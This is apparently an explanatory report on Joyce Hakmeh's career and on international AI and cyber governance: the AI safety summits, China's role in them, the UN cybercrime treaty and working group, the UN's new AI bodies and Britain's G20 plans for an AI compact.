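# Joyce Hakmeh's views on multilateral AI governance and AI safety summits

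## Joyce Hakmeh's work and the forums in question

Joyce Hakmeh is a British-Lebanese specialist in international cyber and technology policy. She was Deputy Director of the International Security Programme at Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, from 2022 to 2025, and is now an Associate Fellow there. Most of her work is on cyberspace diplomacy, which deals with what states may do to one another's computer networks and how they can pursue criminals who operate across borders. She has said much less in public about artificial intelligence. Her work is relevant to it because she has long experience of multilateral governance, in which many states make rules together, usually through a standing body or a negotiated text.

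Since late 2023, states have tried to govern AI together through the United Nations and a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Bletchley meeting dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, so most governments that want a say in the rules have no frontier developer of their own to regulate.

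### Career

Hakmeh holds a master's degree in international law from SOAS, University of London. She first worked in development and humanitarian policy, including for the United Nations Development Programme and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. She joined Chatham House in 2016, according to the institute's current biography, *Joyce Hakmeh*. As a senior research fellow, she led its work on cyber policy. According to an older Chatham House biography, she also chaired the cybercrime working group of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, an international network for cyber capacity-building.

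Capacity-building means helping states gain the skills, institutions and equipment they need to take part in negotiations and carry out the resulting agreements. It matters most to the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. A ministry with two people on cyber policy cannot follow several UN negotiations at once, and a state without trained investigators gains little from a treaty on sharing electronic evidence. As part of her contribution, Hakmeh designed simulation exercises in which senior decision-makers work through a fictional cyber crisis.

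In the same years, she led Chatham House's part in the UN's Open-Ended Working Group, which discussed how states should behave in cyberspace, and in the UN negotiations on a cybercrime treaty. The institute supplied research, held side events and gave what its biography of her calls "direct negotiation support". Another Chatham House biography, from her time as deputy director, lists "leading civil society engagement in UN processes on cyber issues" among her tasks. So she knows these talks as an outside expert, who can brief delegations and argue with them but has no vote.

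She also convened and chaired the UK–China Cyber and Technology Track 1.5 Dialogue. A Track 1.5 dialogue brings officials and outside experts together in an unofficial setting, where officials can test ideas without committing their governments to them. Chatham House says the UK–China meetings covered sensitive technology and security issues, but there is no public account of what anyone said at them. The dialogue is good evidence that Hakmeh has dealt directly with Chinese participants on these subjects. It doesn't show what she thinks China's place in AI governance should be, because a chair's job is to keep both sides talking, which leaves little room for her own opinions.

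For more than eight years Hakmeh was also co-editor and commissioning editor of the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, an academic journal published by Taylor & Francis. Its scope, according to *About this journal*, runs from cyber warfare and internet governance to "emerging technologies such as autonomous weapons and quantum computing". Her co-editor was Emily Taylor, the chief executive of Oxford Information Labs (OXIL), a technology and policy firm.

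Hakmeh has since joined that firm as Senior Associate. OXIL's *Joyce Hakmeh*, the fullest current biography, also lists her as founding director of Cyber Arc, a cyber and technology policy practice. She is therefore now affiliated with a think tank, a research firm and her own practice, and no longer runs a programme at any of the institutions that publish on AI summits.

### From cyber policy to AI

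AI is already part of cyber diplomats' work because attackers use it to find software flaws and write convincing fraudulent messages, defenders use it to spot intrusions, and AI systems are themselves software that someone can break into or steal. In July 2026, the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session. The Paris Peace Forum and the French foreign ministry held a roundtable on AI at one of the first side events, where the host said it had become "quite a buzz topic over the past few months", according to a United Nations transcript. The listed subjects were the use of AI for defence, its use by attackers, and the security of AI systems.

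The political problems overlap too. Cyber security negotiators have argued for two decades over whether existing international law is enough, whether voluntary norms have any effect, how far companies and civil society should take part, and how governments that distrust one another can reach agreement. The same questions have come up again with AI, so someone who has followed the cyber negotiations can offer useful advice on the AI ones, at least about procedure and which compromises tend to hold.

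Hakmeh trained in law and works in policy. She has no special authority on whether a given AI model could help build a weapon or escape its developers' control, and nothing in her biographies suggests that she claims any. Her experience is relevant to how states that disagree about such dangers might still agree on common rules.

### How a summit differs from a UN process

The host of a summit chooses the guests. For Bletchley, the British government invited selected states, leading AI companies, academics and civil society groups, and it decided to include China despite objections at home. The host also has the most control over the text. British officials published summaries of the roundtables on the second day, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) explains that Britain did so as chair and that the summaries were not British policy. A chair's summary is convenient because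 no other government has to sign it. The main product, the Bletchley Declaration, did need agreement. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed it, as the British Foreign Policy Group's *AI Safety Summit* records, and it is not legally binding.

The summits have no treaty or permanent secretariat, so what follows each one depends on who wants to continue the work, and each new host can change the subject. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was supposed to continue the work on frontier risks, but *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, judged that it "pivoted to boosterism" and exposed deep divisions between governments. Some of what Bletchley started has lasted better than its agenda because particular governments paid for it. The UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair an international scientific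 report on AI safety, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, became a template for similar institutes elsewhere, according to a 2024 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank.

Every UN member state may take part in a UN process, whether or not it builds AI. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*, a guide from a digital rights organisation, describes the cyber talks as intergovernmental and only partly open, with barriers that make it harder for civil society to take part meaningfully. States draft the text themselves, in a committee chaired by one of their number, and the work is slow. The UN passed the resolution that set up the cybercrime treaty's drafting committee in December 2019, as Chatham House's *What is the UN cybercrime treaty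 and why does it matter?* (2023) recounts, and negotiations began in early 2022. The General Assembly adopted the text in December 2024, and Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) gives 25 October 2025 as the day it opened for signature, almost six years after the resolution. Such a treaty legally binds only the states that ratify it.

Many UN processes never aim at a treaty. The second Open-Ended Working Group ended in 2025 with a report, and RUSI's *UN Norms* lists among the group's results the confirmation of eleven norms of responsible state behaviour that a smaller group of government experts had agreed ten years earlier. Those norms are voluntary, so in legal force they are much closer to the Bletchley Declaration, which came from an AI safety summit, than to the UN's cybercrime treaty.

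The more dependable difference is continuity. The same working group agreed to set up the Global Mechanism, which has no end date and works in five-year cycles, so a state that loses an argument in one cycle can raise it again in the next. The drawback is that it works by consensus, which in practice lets a few determined states hold up all the others. *From launch to delivery*, by the European technology policy think tank interface, describes how the long quarrel between Russia and China on one side and Western states on the other makes even procedural questions political. A summit host can avoid much of this by leaving out the governments most likely to object, though the resulting statement then carries less weight with them.

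The UN and summit tracks have run in parallel almost from the beginning. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), co-written by a member of the UN's high-level advisory body on AI, notes that the UN launched that body a few days before the Bletchley summit opened. Each track also draws on the other's work. By October 2024 the UN was planning a scientific panel on AI, which the Carnegie Endowment commentary saw as building on the report that Britain had funded.

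### The public record

Most of what Hakmeh has published deals with cyber security, and some of it has nothing to do with multilateral talks. In *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good*, a November 2024 comment for Chatham House, she responded to press reports that a British minister, Pat McFadden, would tell a NATO conference that Russia was ready to cripple Britain with cyberattacks. Hakmeh accepted that the risks in McFadden's speech were real, but objected that ever more alarming language draws attention away from urgent and practical work on security. Her comment doesn't show that she agrees with critics of AI safety summits who have made a similar complaint about talk of catastrophe. Her subject was cyberattacks, and a person can consistently think that ministers exaggerate one danger and understate another.

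Chatham House's *CyberEM Command* (2025), her comment of 6 June 2025, assesses a new British military command that unites cyber, electromagnetic and information operations. It finds that the change could be a large one if the government carries it out well. Her only signed item in the journal, Hakmeh's *Call for articles* (2025), is a single page that invites submissions for the tenth-anniversary issue. As an editor she otherwise selected other people's articles, which do not necessarily reflect her views. The online magazine Tech Policy Press lists her as a contributor, but Tech Policy Press' *Joyce Hakmeh* contains only a short biography.

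Searches under her name turn up no statement on the summits in Seoul, Paris or New Delhi, none on the UN's advisory body or scientific panel on AI, and no podcast or broadcast interview about any of them. She may still have spoken about these subjects, because people in her line of work say a good deal on panels and in closed meetings that nobody transcribes.

The closest candidate for a piece by Hakmeh on the Bletchley summit itself is a Chatham House comment from October 2023 about China's invitation. The subject fits her work well, but her authorship is unconfirmed, so it is safer to attribute the piece to the institute.

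The same caution applies to everything else Chatham House has published on AI, because the institute has no single AI team. The week before Bletchley, Olivia O'Sullivan of its UK in the World Programme told a Chatham House audience that colleagues in International Law, International Security and the Digital Society Initiative were all working on the subject. Four days before the comment on China, the institute published *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), which said the summit was not expected to produce a new international regulatory framework but could be an important first step. Hakmeh may well have agreed, but she was a deputy director in one of several programmes, and a colleague's paper is evidence only of that colleague's opinion.

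## The AI safety summits and China's part in them

The most disputed question before the first summit was whether to invite China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), the comment that Hakmeh may have written, appeared on 30 October, two days before the summit opened at Bletchley.

### The case for inviting China

The comment starts from an apparent contradiction in British policy. The Integrated Review Refresh, the government's 2023 statement of foreign and defence policy, called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". Britain had barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks because of the company's closeness to the Chinese government. Britain and its allies had also blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. In 2022 the heads of the British and American security services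 had made an unprecedented joint appearance to warn about China's growing technical capabilities. The United States, which expected Britain to stay closely aligned with it, had just tightened export controls on advanced AI chips to slow China down.

However, the comment gives several reasons for inviting China. China was one of the leading AI countries. It had already written detailed rules for emerging technology, which would have effects well beyond its borders, and its use of AI tools had shown both the promise and the dangers of the technology. Britain also probably wanted China to join a proposed global AI research body, since China's membership would distinguish it from existing European and transatlantic projects. Several G7 leaders looked likely to stay away from Bletchley, so a Chinese delegation would add weight to the meeting. Existing policy also gave some support for the invitation,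 because the same Integrated Review Refresh left room for "open, constructive and predictable relations" if China's own choices allowed them.

Some of these reasons would not persuade someone outside the British government. China's capability and its regulations matter to anyone who wants rules that work worldwide, but the absence of G7 leaders matters mainly to a host that wants its summit to look important. The comment openly states Britain's ambition to lead on AI governance.

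China had accepted the invitation but seemed to be leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute. Before the summit, and one day after the American chip controls changed, President Xi Jinping announced China's own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, at the forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It called for cooperation between countries and opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures", which the comment takes as a reference to Washington. *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese observers welcomed the invitation as recognition of China's importance but doubted that the summit would achieve much and thought its agenda too exclusive.

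The comment advises Britain to "play the long game" and gradually persuade doubters at home and among its allies that China's involvement was important, while staying cautious about the risks. This advice is sensible but thin, because the comment doesn't set out what Britain should discuss with China and what only with allies. A minister could agree with all of it and still not know whether to admit Chinese officials to a session on testing models.

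### The objection from Liz Truss

Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw China's invitation to the Bletchley summit. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, a telecoms.com report, quotes her claim that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". Truss pointed to Britain's 2020 decision to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks, and argued that the same concerns should have guided the summit's guest list. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead.

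Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to include at least an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers. His AI minister, Viscount Camrose, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that if China had one method of making AI safe and the rest of the world had another, "that would not be safe." According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, Sunak's team also thought that any agreement without China's support would be worth far less.

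Truss and Camrose could both be right, because a government may use AI to control its own population and still have good reason to fear a model that helps terrorists build a weapon. Their real disagreement is over whether such a government can be a dependable partner on a few shared dangers, and neither had much evidence on that in 2023.

The Huawei precedent is also weaker than it looks, because a supplier whose equipment runs a phone network has access to the network for years and is expensive to remove, while a delegation at a two-day conference learns roughly what the host allows. Truss's argument would be stronger against closer cooperation, such as joint testing of advanced models, where sensitive technical knowledge could change hands.

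### What happened at Bletchley

China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended the first day of the summit, when China signed the Bletchley Declaration with the other participants. *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023), apparently a repost of a news agency report, says that Wu appeared at no public event on the second day. A journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the second day. Sunak avoided the question but said that he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process. According to the report's headline, China did take part in the leaders' meeting, so Wu seems to have missed only the public events.

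The comment's main prediction, that China's presence would make the summit matter more and help Britain's standing, was right. *From Turing to Tomorrow* calls the declaration the first joint commitment on global AI risk that all the leading AI nations had signed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credits Britain with acting as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. In the TIME article *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, Henshall (2023) also found China's involvement significant, but noted that questions remained about its cooperation with the United States.

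The proposed research body came about in a different form, as Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which reviews existing evidence. It has the broad membership hoped for in the comment. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a group of 100 experts with an advisory panel from thirty countries, including China and the United States, as well as the UN, the EU and the OECD.

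It is harder to say whether the invitation changed anything inside China. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2024 that concern about catastrophic risks had grown among Chinese AI specialists since Bletchley, and China's leaders often praise the summit. But in a later study (2025), Carnegie traces this concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. It treats Bletchley as one of several international contacts that led to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a Chinese counterpart to safety institutes elsewhere. The invitation probably helped people in China who were already worried.

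### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The second summit met in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 and produced a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Its more ambitious result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below that level. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found that the commitments had limited practical effect. Almost two years later, several companies still had not published the safety frameworks they had promised, and the companies varied in their openness to outside evaluation.

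The French hosts of the February 2025 summit in Paris broadened its subject and guest list. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, more than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries, which made consensus much harder but helped France attract investment. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for its AI sector. The final statement, which the Canadian Prime Minister's office also published, prioritizes the public interest and narrowing digital divides between countries. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed it.

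China signed the declaration at the Paris AI summit, but the United States and Britain declined (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Their reasons differed. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't deal with national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

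The October 2023 comment asked whether Britain could bring a hesitant China into a common effort. Fifteen months later, China signed the Paris summit statement and Britain did not. This doesn't mean that China had become the more safety-minded of the two, since Britain objected partly because the statement contained too little about security. China gave up little by signing a text on inclusion and development, which also suited Xi's own initiative. But Britain's refusal made it a less convincing mediator. Chinese participants still discussed safety outside the formal talks. Fu Ying, a former Chinese ambassador to London, told a panel before the summit that tension with the United States was harming progress on safety, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. The China AI Safety and Development Association also launched in Paris.

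The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in a Global South country and went further in the same direction. Its declaration does not mention frontier AI. The companies made new promises to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. IAPS considers these promises a retreat from Seoul. Meanwhile, some company executives who attended were predicting extremely powerful systems within a few years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international AI agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

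The American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright. Yet the United States endorsed the declaration, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. China still advocated multilateral governance, but it sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris and mostly repeated earlier positions. The summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, which may explain China's low profile.

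The summit texts became milder on frontier risks after Seoul. A new American administration and hosts with their own priorities explain the change better than China's presence does. RUSI similarly described the Paris meeting as an adjustment to the politics after the American election, with less appetite for significant regulation. China's presence can't be the reason, because China also attended Bletchley and signed the declaration that dealt with those risks directly.

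### Whether the summits work

*Do AI summits work?* (2026), published by Hakmeh's institute, Chatham House, during the New Delhi summit, acknowledges that each summit made a little progress. But it finds the results too weak given how fast the technology is developing, and the meetings too crowded, with too many competing agendas, to produce a real agreement on governance. Any global agreement would also need the United States and China, whose companies are racing each other.

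It proposes starting smaller, with groups of scientists, regional meetings and technical standards bodies working out and testing solutions. Larger gatherings would then adopt the ones that had earned trust. It cites Bengio's report as one example, because scientists can sometimes build confidence in findings across political divides. States with a reputation for building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, could then promote the results. IAPS expected Switzerland to host the next AI summit and Singapore to hold a scientific exchange on safety research, so both may soon have the chance to do this.

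Small expert groups find agreement easier partly because they can't bind anyone, but their proposals still need the approval of the same two governments when they reach a larger meeting. The Chatham House comment concedes much of this, noting that the United States did not back the AI Safety Report and warning that small groups can reproduce the inequalities of power that have held back larger ones. A month later, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that fast progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. On that view, small groups are still useful because governments would have proposals ready to adopt when the crisis came.

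### Britain's G20 plan

Britain is now trying again with a large gathering, the 2027 summit of the G20 group of major economies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that in September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and the leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

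Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

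Britain's AI Security Institute, the renamed AI Safety Institute, will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

The plan is more urgent than the Paris or New Delhi texts were. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a letter in which the institute told Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said it was highly uncertain. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. Even so, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that his government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. If the talks drag on, Britain could have neither an agreement nor a law.

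China belongs to the G20, so this time Britain doesn't have to decide whether to invite it, but it still has to find a text that both Beijing and Washington will accept. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but only with American and Chinese support. Washington's conduct in New Delhi suggests that a voluntary compact has the better chance. Even in a voluntary compact, independent checks may be the hardest part to agree, because American and Chinese companies would have to show outsiders how they manage their most advanced models.

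## The United Nations, the Global South, and joining cyber and AI rules

Most governments have no seat of their own at the G20, so the UN is the main place where they can argue about rules for technology. Most of what Hakmeh has signed on multilateral governance concerns the UN.

### Hakmeh's signed work on the UN cyber talks

In December 2019 Russia won a UN General Assembly vote, 79 to 60 with 33 abstentions, to begin work on a cybercrime treaty. A month later, *A New UN Cybercrime Treaty?* (Hakmeh and Peters 2020) set out what the countries that voted against it should do next. Hakmeh wrote the paper with Allison Peters, then at Third Way, an American think tank. They feared that the resolution's vague description of criminal computer use would help authoritarian governments justify persecuting opponents. They also thought a new treaty could delay cooperation under the Budapest Convention,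 the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, which then had 64 parties.

Most of Hakmeh and Peters's advice concerned the undecided governments, or "swing states". The abstentions outnumbered the 19-vote margin, so these governments could have changed the result. Hakmeh and Peters wanted Western states to answer complaints about the existing treaty and show what its members gained from it, rather than only repeat their objections to a new one.

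They also argued that the UN's debates on digital technology "should be better linked". Three General Assembly committees were handling these issues, and cybercrime was discussed separately from state behaviour, so a delegation with little technical expertise could easily lose track. Yet the two subjects depend on each other, because prosecuting hackers, including those who work for a state, is one way to enforce the norms on state behaviour. Hakmeh and Peters accepted that the UN might have good reasons to keep the talks apart. They asked like-minded governments to explain the connections and offer capacity-building, so that undecided states could make informed decisions.

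This proposal is awkward because the training was meant both to help weaker states take part and to win them over to one camp. A 2023 Chatham House explainer with no confirmed author warned that conditional capacity-building agreements can reinforce global inequalities. A government that needs trained investigators could fairly ask for them without promising to support a particular treaty.

Hakmeh's interest in non-state voices shows mainly in what she organised. Before the treaty negotiations began, her programme helped to run regional consultations for civil society, academics and companies, and EU Cyber Direct's *Strengthening inclusive cybercrime policymaking* names her in its account of the European one. In June 2023 she interviewed the chair of the negotiations, the Algerian diplomat Faouzia Mebarki, and asked what outsiders had contributed. Mebarki (2023), in *Global protection against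 cybercrime now within reach*, replied that several provisions would depend on service providers' cooperation, so states had to hear their concerns, and that outsiders could also speak at the formal sessions. These were Mebarki's views, and as chair she needed everyone's goodwill. Hakmeh chose the questions, including one about how the treaty talks would affect multilateral cyber governance more widely.

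The *Journal of Cyber Policy* later printed the interview under Hakmeh's name. She has signed several items there besides the call for articles. EconPapers' index of the journal lists a 2024 article on the cybercrime convention, two editorials from 2025 and a 2026 conversation with her fellow editors. One of the editorials opens an issue largely about AI governance, whose topics include the geopolitics of computing power and whether talk of artificial general intelligence distracts from governing digital technology. Of her known signed works, this editorial is the closest to the subject, but the articles' conclusions are those of their writers.

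### What smaller states wanted from the treaty

Many developing countries were keen on the treaty that Hakmeh and Peters had doubted. Chatham House's *Can a cybercrime convention for all be achieved?* (2022), another piece without a confirmed author, reports their delegations as saying that international cooperation on cybercrime often fails because states that are willing to help lack the capacity. Richer states already had experienced investigators and regional bodies such as Europol, so they had less to lose if the talks collapsed.

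Some developing states asked for commitments on technology transfer. Other states refused, because some of the equipment could also have military uses and governments might abuse it. The committee aimed for consensus but could fall back on a two-thirds vote, which made it harder for a few states to block the whole text.

Seventy-two states signed the finished convention in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Hanoi Convention*. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The worry that Hakmeh and Peters raised in 2020 persists. Digital Watch's *UN cybercrime treaty signed in Hanoi amid rights concerns* reports that critics fear the text could criminalise security research and dissent. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime responds that the treaty contains rights protections.

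### What the Open-Ended Working Group achieved

The Open-Ended Working Group's (OEWG) agenda covered threats, international law, voluntary norms, capacity-building and confidence-building measures (arrangements that lower the risk of misunderstanding between governments). Delegates held eleven formal sessions over four years, and Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG’s legacy* describes further meetings and town halls in between. The group's annual progress reports were not binding, but as Global Partners Digital notes, they shaped the record of what states thought and expected of one another.

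Any delegation could block a text, but the group still got results. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, count three agreed progress reports and a final report, and credit the group with a directory of contact points that governments can use to reach the right official in another country during an incident. Komaitis (2026), in *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*, is therefore wrong to claim that the group repeatedly failed to agree on final reports. The Stimson Center records that it adopted its last final report on 11 July 2025.

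A fairer criticism is that states reached agreement by accepting weak texts. In *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, Bean called the final report a significant breakthrough but found that it fell short on putting the norms into practice and that meaningful language had been watered down. According to an analysis in Lawfare, UN consensus now comes from fitting opposed views into one document, which makes the commitments hard to carry out.

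There is also no penalty for ignoring them. The Carnegie Endowment found that publicly blaming states for cyberattacks does little to restrain them. It also quotes the security researcher Dave Aitel as saying that "every government disagrees internally" about limits on hacking. Diplomats may promise restraint while their intelligence services carry on hacking. An AI agreement would face the same problem if defence ministries wanted the models that diplomats had promised to restrict.

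The OEWG's most lasting result is the Global Mechanism, which states launched on 30 and 31 March 2026. CircleID's *Breaking Ground* says it has a yearly plenary, a working group on threats, norms and law, and another only for capacity-building. At the opening session, Nauru's delegate said the country faced the same threats as larger nations but had a fraction of their resources. The delegate would judge the new forum by "the equity of its process and the accessibility of its support", according to the United Nations' *First Organizational Session of the new Global Mechanism*.

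EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that a permanent forum can take up technologies that did not exist when states wrote its mandate. The Mechanism could therefore take up AI. However, Binding Hook's *From launch to delivery, the UN’s new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (2026) argues that states should focus on carrying out existing commitments instead of adding new ones. Time spent on AI would leave less time for that work.

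### The UN's new AI bodies

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and gathers evidence for policymakers. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to every government. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) calls it the UN's first universal platform on the subject, but it cannot make binding rules.

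The panel and the Dialogue both had their first real test in July 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports the panel's warning that the evidence governments need for sound AI policy may arrive too late to be useful. The Dialogue then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where governments and outside groups could give their views but were not negotiating a binding agreement. At the AI for Good summit in Geneva that week, the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

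The AI for Good Global Commission also launched at the summit. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, and its job is to widen access to AI and build trust in it. The American and Chinese governments are not represented. Neither are civil society groups and academics, some of whom protested in an open letter. The commission makes no rules, so the exclusion matters less than it would in a negotiation. Still, outsiders had more opportunity to be heard in the cybercrime talks.

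### The case for including more states

Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation, interviewed in Devex's *Mind the AI gap*, says more than 100 countries have no place in forums such as the G7 and G20 where governments discuss AI. The Bletchley summit drew a similar complaint for inviting few countries, and about one in seven UN members signed its declaration. A small meeting was easier to run and most of the companies that mattered could attend, but a dangerous model can harm people in countries that had no say in how its developer tested it.

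An invitation does not solve this by itself. Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* warns that participation may be merely symbolic for governments with little computing power or expertise. *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, similarly argued that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion", and called for institutions that can test and verify AI systems.

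CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* reports that two coalitions of civil society groups went further, objecting that a few large companies, mostly American and Chinese, hold too much of the world's AI resources and decision-making power. In Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, a participant from Nepal found little discussion of the environment, Indigenous communities or people with disabilities, despite universal attendance.

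The OEWG is one precedent for bringing such states in. Chatham House listed it among the models others had proposed for AI in a comment on the Bletchley summit, dated 26 October 2023. Hakmeh led the institute's work on the OEWG, but nothing shows that she wrote the comment. The comment describes the OEWG as imperfect but credits it with making governments learn about cyber technology, encouraging them to state publicly what they consider responsible behaviour, and letting outside organisations contribute.

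Other models on the list had stronger enforcement. One was a monitoring body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and another followed civil aviation, where an international body checks whether states enforce common standards. For AI, a small group of countries could adopt minimum standards and restrict trade with everyone else. The comment did not favor any one model, because every design has to trade inclusion against speed and broad support against enforcement. It said the process should give due prominence to Global South voices and suggested a Global South country as a possible partner for hosting the next summit, though it did not criticize Bletchley's guest list.

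The OEWG is a good model for educating governments about AI, but a much weaker one for controlling the technology. Its norms apply to states, many of which can carry out cyberattacks, whereas a handful of companies build frontier AI. An AI forum that copied the OEWG would need some way to reach those companies.

### An AI-assisted attack on a hospital

In 2017, malicious code disrupted hospitals across England and damaged more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). If a criminal gang now used an AI model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, lock the patient records and demand a ransom, the gang, the hospital and the model's developer could each be in a different country.

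The Global Mechanism deals with the governments. Under the existing voluntary norms, a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for harmful cyber operations. The hospital's government could look up its counterpart in the contact directory and ask for help. The norms provide no penalty if the other government claims to know nothing about the gang, and they require nothing of the developer.

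Once the cybercrime treaty is in force, police pursuing the gang could ask another member state to preserve data quickly, share electronic evidence and extradite suspects. But this works only between states that have ratified the treaty, and only if both have investigators who can handle the evidence. A conviction would also come long after patients had missed their treatment. The treaty is about criminal justice and does not cover how a developer should test a model before release.

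That question is for the AI bodies. The scientific panel could assess how much such models help attackers, and governments could discuss testing and access at the Dialogue. Neither body can investigate the attack or order the developer to improve its safeguards. The developer may have promised at the Seoul summit to assess such risks, but that promise was also voluntary.

The hospital also needs protection before an attack, and all three forums have little to offer for that. An AI model could find the flaw and help fix it first. According to Chatham House's 2026 comment, Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber skills, to 12 partners and just over 40 other organisations. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, but most of the world did not. A hospital elsewhere would have had to wait for someone with access to find the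 flaw.

### Whether to join the talks

The hospital's government would need to follow all three sets of talks, probably through different ministries. Chatham House's *Closing the space between cybercrime and cybersecurity* notes that cybercrime often falls to justice and interior ministries, while the UN has handled threats to infrastructure in separate talks on state behaviour. AI adds another set of officials. If all these officials do not coordinate, their rules may not match. AI negotiators could restrict a tool that cyber officials want hospitals to have, or two forums could ask for reports of the same incident in different formats. Cheney (2026), in *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*, reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, has admitted that so many parallel conversations about AI mean fragmentation.

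The two fields could also share methods. The Paris Peace Forum's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025) offers a five-step method for deciding what governance an AI risk needs, drawing on existing cybersecurity frameworks. According to the United Nations listing, the roundtable that the Forum and France held alongside the Global Mechanism's July session had the more immediate aim of sharing AI's benefits for cyber defence fairly.

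In a 2020 article, Hakmeh and Peters supported closer links between the talks on cybercrime and those on state behaviour. They argued that fragmentation confuses newer participants and that the subjects depend on each other, reasons that would also apply to AI. But they wrote more than five years before the UN created its AI bodies, so the article is not evidence that Hakmeh wants to join those bodies to the cyber talks. Even within cyber policy, they asked for better explanations and training, not a merger.

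Merging the cyber and AI talks would have serious drawbacks. Komaitis warns that governments have long used security to justify more control over the internet, and that AI strengthens the temptation because the threats are now real. In a joint forum, urgent talk of cyberattacks could crowd out the South Centre's concerns about workers, digital skills and a fair share of AI's benefits. Human rights could also suffer. In *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Anjum (2026) see the treaty's state-centred approach as a possible precedent for AI talks. Old disputes would carry over into the AI talks too, and a government could hold up an AI text to win a concession on cyber norms. Shared definitions, joint briefings and a common contact directory would bring much of the benefit of a merger with less risk.

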